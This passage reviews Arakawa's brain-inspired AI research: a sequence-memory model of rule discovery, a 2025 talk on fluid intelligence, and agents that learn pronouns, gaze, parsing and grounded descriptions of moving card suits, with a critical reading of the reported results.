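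Arakawa's solution gives each event its own hidden state. The first A activates cell 1, B activates cell 2, the next A activates cell 3, and so on. Cell 1 leads only to cell 2 and cell 3 only to cell 4, so the order is unambiguous even though cells 1 and 3 both stand for A. The network forms the links after a single exposure, much as a synapse can strengthen briefly after one burst of activity. The links run both forward and backward. Each cell's activity fades with time, and when the network needs a new cell, it reuses the least active one and loses what that cell had stored.

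This also offers a way to avoid the binding problem that Arakawa wrote about in 2013. If the eyes move from a red square to a blue circle, the two objects activate different cells, and the network can keep their colours apart.

Arakawa (2024), in *A Neural Model of Rule Discovery with Relatively Short-Term Sequence Memory*, used this memory for a smaller matching task. Each episode has four steps: a cue, a sample, a target and the answer. The sample and target each have two attributes. The cue indicates which attribute matters, and the other is a dummy that stays the same throughout the episode. The agent can only choose which attribute to attend to, and it remembers only what it attended to. It succeeds if it correctly predicts whether the answer will be "match" or "no match".

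Suppose the cue points to the first attribute, which is 10 in the sample and 01 in the target. An agent that attends to that attribute both times stores "cue 1, then 10, then 01, then no match", which will be correct whenever those events recur. An agent that attends to the dummy stores a sequence whose next prediction may be right only by luck.

After each episode, the agent goes backward along the links from the last cell in the sequence it followed, giving every cell a positive value if the prediction was correct and a negative value if it was wrong. With this reverse replay, the agent needs much less experience to learn than with the many reinforcement learning methods that pass value back gradually over repeated trials. Neuroscientists have observed reverse replay in the hippocampus, but they do not know how it might reinforce behaviour.

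In a new episode, the agent recalls all the good sequences that match events so far and chooses each possible next action with a probability proportional to the number of those sequences in which it came next. If the agent next attended to the first attribute in three of them and to the second in one, it now attends to the first with a probability of 75%. Some randomness is useful because a sequence may have succeeded by chance.

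There are 16 possible episodes, and two choices of attention at both the sample and the target bring the total to 64 cases. Arakawa ran the model ten times with each of several memory sizes. After 200 episodes, the average results were:

| Cells | Correct | Wrong | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 300 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
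| 500 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

With 100 memory cells, the model scored only 0.16 above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, mainly because it often had nothing to recall. When it made a prediction, it was right about 92% of the time, and random guesses in the remaining cases would have raised its score to about 0.80. Each sequence takes four cells, so storing all 64 cases would take 256, which would explain the improvement between 200 and 300 cells. Adding cells did not always eliminate the failures. Arakawa suspected a conflict between exploring at random and sticking to hypotheses that had already worked.

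It is less clear that the model discovers a rule. The environment presents all 16 episodes in every block of 16, so after 200 episodes the agent has seen each about 12 times. It ends up with separate facts, such as "cue 1, then 10, then 01, then no match", rather than a general rule to answer yes if the sample and target are the same. If the sample and target took a new value, the stored sequences would not help. Arakawa had warned about this weakness in 2020, when recommending different maps for training and testing.

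Arakawa acknowledged in the paper that the model memorizes by rote and does not generalize. In a blog post with the same title, Arakawa replied that most fluid intelligence tasks are one-shot and would not require generalization. Although a person meets a given Raven's puzzle only once, solving it requires generalizing within the puzzle, by applying a relation from the first two rows to different figures in the third. Arakawa had made much the same point in the 2022 proposal, writing that such tasks require abstraction because the same situation does not normally recur.

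The post names Raven's matrices and ARC as better tests of more general ability. ARC is a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. A week after the post, ARC's organizers announced that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.5% on the first version of the test, using a very large amount of computing power. Arakawa's model cannot attempt either test because it cannot process images or attend to two attributes at once.

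Arakawa also suggested using the memory for planning. An agent could try actions in a simulation, remember the sequences that failed, and replay a successful one in the real world. The memory would then provide the record of explored paths called for in the 2020 survey, but Arakawa did not test the idea in the paper.

### The 2025 talk to neurologists

On 21 May 2025 Arakawa presented this view of fluid intelligence to the Japanese Society of Neurology in Osaka. The symposium, *Frontal lobe function in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), brought together neuropsychologists and AI scientists. Its organizers wrote that AI's responses "suggest fluid intelligence and executive function".

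Arakawa instead argued that the essence of fluid intelligence is search, because people try things when their learned skills fail. Older AI programs searched but hardly learned, so Arakawa classed their intelligence as entirely fluid. Deep learning systems acquire their skills from data, so Arakawa classed theirs as "basically" all crystallized, stressing "basically" because many newer systems, such as ChatGPT, combine deep learning with search. Arakawa did not consider search alone enough, since a program can search blindly. Raven's matrices also require the solver to find relations, remember sequences and keep track of which hypotheses have succeeded or failed.

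The distinction explains why Arakawa has put architecture before learning in this work. It is weaker as an argument about what deep learning can do. Arakawa told the neurologists that deep learning's performance is crystallized "by definition", but only a test can show whether a trained network will solve a puzzle unlike any in its training data. If a language model can learn to try out hypotheses as it works through a problem, learning may produce the kind of search that Arakawa wanted to build in.

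Arakawa was also less sure than before that AGI would need neuroscience. One slide reads "Ten years ago we believed so", followed by "Now we are unsure". Arakawa thought current AI might reach AGI without it, but still expected neuroscience to be useful for human-like AI. As in 2019, Arakawa thought such AI would be dangerous in the way humans are but could help people understand humans.

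## Models of vision and language acquisition, 2017 to 2026

In 2016, Arakawa had been surer of the value of neuroscience, arguing in *Realizing Linguistic Functions via the Whole Brain Architecture Approach* that mimicking the brain's entire architecture would be an advantageous way to give AGI human-level language. Large language models have since become fluent without doing this. But Arakawa was also interested in how people acquire language. *Memo: AGI Research Map 2023-01* contrasts systems that learn from large collections of text with those that learn as infants do, by interacting with speakers and inferring what they intend. Arakawa's language models are early steps towards the second kind.

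### Learning "I" and "you" from one caretaker

In September 2016 Arakawa planned an experiment with two simulated robots, a learner called Luca and a caretaker. The caretaker would give commands such as "turn right" in Interlingua, a constructed language with a largely Romance vocabulary, and would smile and say "Good!" when Luca obeyed. According to *Research Update (2017-06)* (2017), Arakawa later dropped the robot simulator because it would have taken too much time, and added pronouns to the verbs. Arakawa presented the result in *Simulating the Usage Acquisition of Two-Word Sentences* (2017) at a conference on biologically inspired cognitive architectures.

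Pronouns are hard to learn because their reference changes with the speaker. A child whose mother always calls it "you" could reasonably conclude that "you" is its name. Listening to other people talk to each other would correct the mistake. Arakawa said earlier work had not addressed whether a learner could acquire pronouns with only one caretaker, and wanted to find out.

The learner "babbled", choosing actions and two-word sentences from small repertoires. The caretaker reinforced these by acknowledging them, and also reinforced some sentences by doing what the learner expected. For example, a learner that said "I turn" while turning might get an acknowledgement, and one that said "you turn" might see the caretaker turn. Through this game, the learner learned which agents and actions the words stood for.

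Arakawa gave the learner an internal symbol for each agent and action in advance, so it had to match words to concepts but not form the concepts. Arakawa also fixed the word order as subject, then verb. Babbling gets slow as the vocabulary grows, because there are more sentences to try. With two pronouns, five verbs make 10 sentences and 1,000 verbs make 2,000. Arakawa hoped to have an agent learn the word order next, perhaps with an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences. The model that learned to produce longer sentences in 2025 used a simpler network.

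### Gaze, surprise and a cursor

Human eyes pick up fine detail only near the centre of the visual field, so a person comparing two separate objects has to look at each in turn and combine what they see. This is active vision, and it is needed to describe a scene with several objects. Arakawa wrote a basic gaze program in July 2023 and, in *Basic Salience - Saccade model*, mentioned experiments on learning words from vision as a possible next step.

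A larger agent followed in 2024. Its world was a grid with card-suit symbols and two cursors, one of which the agent could move and use to drag symbols around. The agent had coarse peripheral vision, a blurred black-and-white map of its field of view in which edges and recent changes stood out. It used that map to decide where to look next:

priority = salience + random noise + damping × previous priority

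Salience measures how much a place stands out. The last term carries over some of the earlier priority, so with a damping of 0.5, a flash that scored 1 would add 0.5 at the next step and 0.25 at the one after. The gaze moved to the place with the highest priority. This part involved no learning, and Arakawa tuned the weights by hand.

Arakawa fed the sharp central image to a β-VAE, a network that learns to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. He hoped that each number would come to represent a separate factor in the image. After about 10,000 episodes the network could generally rebuild the images from ten numbers, but he did not find any numbers that corresponded to the elements in them. This is a problem for word learning because there would be no clear subset of the numbers to link to a word like "diamond".

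The agent's reward came from surprise, which Arakawa defined as the change in the central image multiplied by the error in predicting that change. If the image changes by 2 units and the error is 0.5, the reward is 1. Once learning reduces the error to 0.1, the same change gives a reward of only 0.2. The cursor module reused Arakawa's model of the cortex and basal ganglia. It learned to earn about three times as much reward as random trials, which averaged 0.12.

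For that test, however, Arakawa had not trained the predictor of changes, so the reward could not fade with familiarity. The result therefore shows only that the agent learned to make things change in front of it, not that it learned to look for the unexpected. When Arakawa trained the predictor separately, its error fell to zero at around episode 150. In the combined system, zero error would also mean no reward, so the agent might eventually have no incentive to act in such a simple world.

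### A parser without a grammar

Words in a sentence form groups inside larger groups. In "the small dog sleeps", "small dog" is a group within "the small dog", and the verb applies to the whole larger group. A parser is a program that finds these groups. Arakawa's 1995 pronoun program had used hand-corrected grammatical analyses, but children learn their first language without being given an explicit grammar. In *Implementation of a Parser without Grammar with Neural Sequence Memory* (2025), Arakawa tried to build the groups from statistics on which word classes occur together.

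The parser gets the word classes from a dictionary. An earlier experiment, *CBOW and Part-of-Speech Clustering* (2024), suggests that a learner might find them itself. Arakawa trained a small network to predict each word from its two neighbours, using 500 sentences made from 20 words in seven classes. Words of the same class ended up with similar representations because they appear in similar positions. A hundred sentences were too few, and a further step to sort the words into classes did not always work.

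For "the small dog sleeps", the parser looks up each word's class (article, adjective, noun, intransitive verb) and stores the classes in order in Arakawa's neural sequence memory. It then scores each neighbouring pair by how often the second class follows the first. In Arakawa's first test grammar, an adjective comes before a noun 80% of the time, an article before an adjective 20% of the time, and a noun before an intransitive verb at most 40% of the time. The parser therefore joins "small" and "dog".

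The new group needs a class of its own, and a small network predicts one from the neighbours. Between an article and a verb it predicts a noun. Nouns follow articles 80% of the time, so "the" joins the group next. The larger group now stands between the start of the sentence and a verb, where the network predicts a proper noun, such as "Taro". Adding the verb completes the tree:

((the (small dog)) sleeps)

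Arakawa writes the score as p(head|tail), which literally means the reverse probability, that of the first class given the second. This is probably a slip, because the reverse probability would join "the" to "small" first and give the wrong tree, which does not fit the results.

Arakawa generated pairs of datasets from two versions of the grammar, one with set probabilities for some rules and one without, and parsed each dataset using statistics from the other dataset in its pair. The score is the edit distance per word, which reflects how many changes would turn the parser's tree into the correct one and is zero for a perfect parse.

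| How the parser chose pairs | Grammar with set probabilities | Grammar without them |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| By frequency | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| By conditional probability | 0 | 0.65 |

Frequency alone misleads the parser, since some pairs are common only because their members are common. In the first grammar, a noun followed by an intransitive verb should appear about 20 times in 100 sentences, and an adjective followed by a noun about 15 times. A parser that relied on frequency would therefore join "dog" to "sleeps" first.

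Conditional probability also sometimes failed in the second grammar, where ties are more common. In a sentence like "the small dog soundly sleeps", the parser attached the adverb to "the small dog" instead of to the verb. The perfect score in the first grammar therefore depended on probabilities that happened to match the sentence structure.

Real languages may or may not suit the parser as well as the artificial grammars Arakawa tested, which had no conjunctions, prepositional phrases or sentences with several clauses. Arakawa suggested trying collections of parsed English and of speech recorded with children, but did not compare the parser with earlier ones that also work without a grammar. The parser is also helped by a built-in assumption that every group has exactly two parts. Whether the brain groups words this way is an open question that Arakawa left to neuroscientists.

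### Describing moving card suits

The parser handles classes of words without representing what individual words mean. Arakawa's next language model instead connected words to things in view and did not use grammatical trees.

*A Language Model Grounded to a Simple Visual Environment with Active Vision* (2025) describes an agent that watches a stage, reads a live commentary in Interlingua and learns to produce its own. One or two card suits in different colours move around the stage, bounce off the walls and each other, and sometimes change direction. The environment produces the commentary, with sentences such as *Corde jalne passa Diamante* ("yellow heart passes diamond") and *Spada va dextre con Corde* ("spade goes right with heart").

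Training had three stages:

1. The agent learned from text alone which words occur in similar places, using 53,982 sentences. Arakawa gave the network ten internal units for 20 words, so that it would have to represent categories. Colours, shapes and directions formed separate clusters.
2. It watched a single figure for 100 episodes and built a table of which shape and colour words go with which visual features.
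3. It watched two figures for 2,000 episodes and learned to predict the next word of the commentary, and when to shift its gaze.

During the third stage, the commentary guides the agent's gaze. If the agent is looking at a heart when the text mentions a diamond, the mismatch shifts its gaze to a figure that fits the word better, with some preference for figures that stand out.

When the agent produces its own sentences, it has no commentary to follow. If it starts by looking at the heart, the network receives the previous word, the heart's shape and colour, and information about movement and nearby figures, and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The agent samples a word from these probabilities. After *Corde passa* ("heart passes"), the network predicts a shape word. A transitive verb followed by a shape word triggers a gaze shift, so the agent looks at the diamond, and the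 diamond's features lead it to say *Diamante*. The network also receives a signal that the gaze has moved, which helps it distinguish the object from the subject.

The agent also avoids the binding problem by looking at one figure at a time, so it does not mix up the heart's colour with the diamond's.

The agent then generated 2,642 sentences, 87% of which had a shape word as the subject. Where a colour followed, it matched the figure's real colour 84% of the time. Arakawa scored the other parts of the sentence only where the subject matched a figure on the stage. In the results below, recall is the share of the expected descriptions that the agent produced, and precision is the share of its descriptions that were right.

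| Part of the sentence | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | 63% | 70% |
| Direction | 82% | 82% |
| "Moving along with" phrase | 61% | 85% |
| Object | 75% | 100% |

Arakawa took the object score as confirmation that the gaze mechanism works. The agent left out a quarter of the objects it should have mentioned but never named a wrong one. However, the stage had only two figures, so when the gaze left the subject, it could only move to the other figure. A stage with three or more figures would be a harder test. Arakawa also didn't report results for a version of the agent without gaze shifts, which would show how much the shifts contribute.

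The model chose verbs poorly, as Arakawa acknowledged. Random guessing would get about 48% right because some verbs are much more common than others, and always choosing the most common verb might do better. If the random guesses follow the verbs' frequencies, one verb must make up at least 48% of the cases. Arakawa puts *va* ("goes") at a third, so another verb would make up about 60%, and always choosing it would come close to the model's 63% recall. Arakawa suggested making the animation smoother to improve the choice of verb.

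The agent never described a collision between two figures. Collisions were rare, so it probably had too few examples to learn from, even though a built-in routine signalled when one was likely. Arakawa proposed adding episodic memory, which can store a single event. The environment supplied shapes and colours as ready-made features, and fixed routines worked out the movement. The model therefore tests how an agent describes a scene but not how it learns to see one, which the 2024 agent had difficulty with.

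### Massive datasets and backpropagation

Engineers more often connect language to vision by training a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on many images with descriptions. Arakawa accepts this method as engineering but objects to it as a model of human learning because it relies on massive datasets and "deep" backpropagation.

Backpropagation compares a network's output with the right answer and passes the error backward, layer by layer, to work out how much to adjust each connection. Critics usually object that neurons have no known way to send such precise errors back through many layers. Arakawa's model also learns by backpropagation, though its networks have only one hidden layer. The objection still applies to a shallow network, though less strongly, and Arakawa suggested replacing backpropagation with a more biologically plausible method.

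Arakawa's model is small, but it also used a lot of data. Its first stage alone used about 2,700 sentences for every word in the vocabulary, and Arakawa conceded that people learn from far fewer.

The two objections are also separate, and other researchers have worked on each. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used machine learning to model how words become attached to things, starting from a child's view of the world. Their work addresses the amount and kind of data without requiring a new learning method. *Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain* (2025) is closer to Arakawa's aims. It describes a system, built on widely accepted principles of neuroscience, that starts with no knowledge of a language and learns words, syntax and meaning from whole sentences.

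That system models the brain more closely than Arakawa's does, and it has been tested on several natural languages. But it receives each sentence while the matching representations are already active in its sensory and motor areas, whereas Arakawa's agent, like a child, has to look for the object that a word refers to.

### The 2026 research plan

In *Research Plan (Review) as of 2026-01*, Arakawa says the overall goal of this work is a language-learning agent. Because nobody can build one all at once, Arakawa has been building its parts separately, in environments simple enough to avoid difficult pattern recognition and heavy computing. The parser and the card-suit model are two of those parts, and Arakawa has not yet joined them. The plan was still the newest post on Arakawa's blog in late April 2026.

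Over the next couple of years, Arakawa plans to model two further abilities. One is working out what another agent intends, perhaps following the work of the developmental psychologist Andrew Meltzoff. In one of Meltzoff's experiments, toddlers watched an adult try and fail to pull a toy apart. Many then did what the adult had intended and pulled it apart, though they had never seen it done.

The other is fast mapping, or learning a word from very few exposures. Arakawa thinks it may depend on the first ability as well as on episodic memory. If a caretaker says "whisk" in a kitchen full of unfamiliar objects, a child has to work out which one the caretaker means and then remember the occasion. The card-suit agent didn't face this problem, because the commentary it heard always described what was on the stage and it could hear each word thousands of times.

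Arakawa had already put off the question of intentions in the 2016 plan. The caretaker was also going to announce its own actions, with sentences like "I go to the blue one", but Arakawa set this aside because the learner would have had to recognize what the caretaker was doing. Arakawa designed the 2024 environment partly to prepare for work on understanding other people's actions. The agent controlled only one of the two cursors, so the other could in principle stand for someone else.
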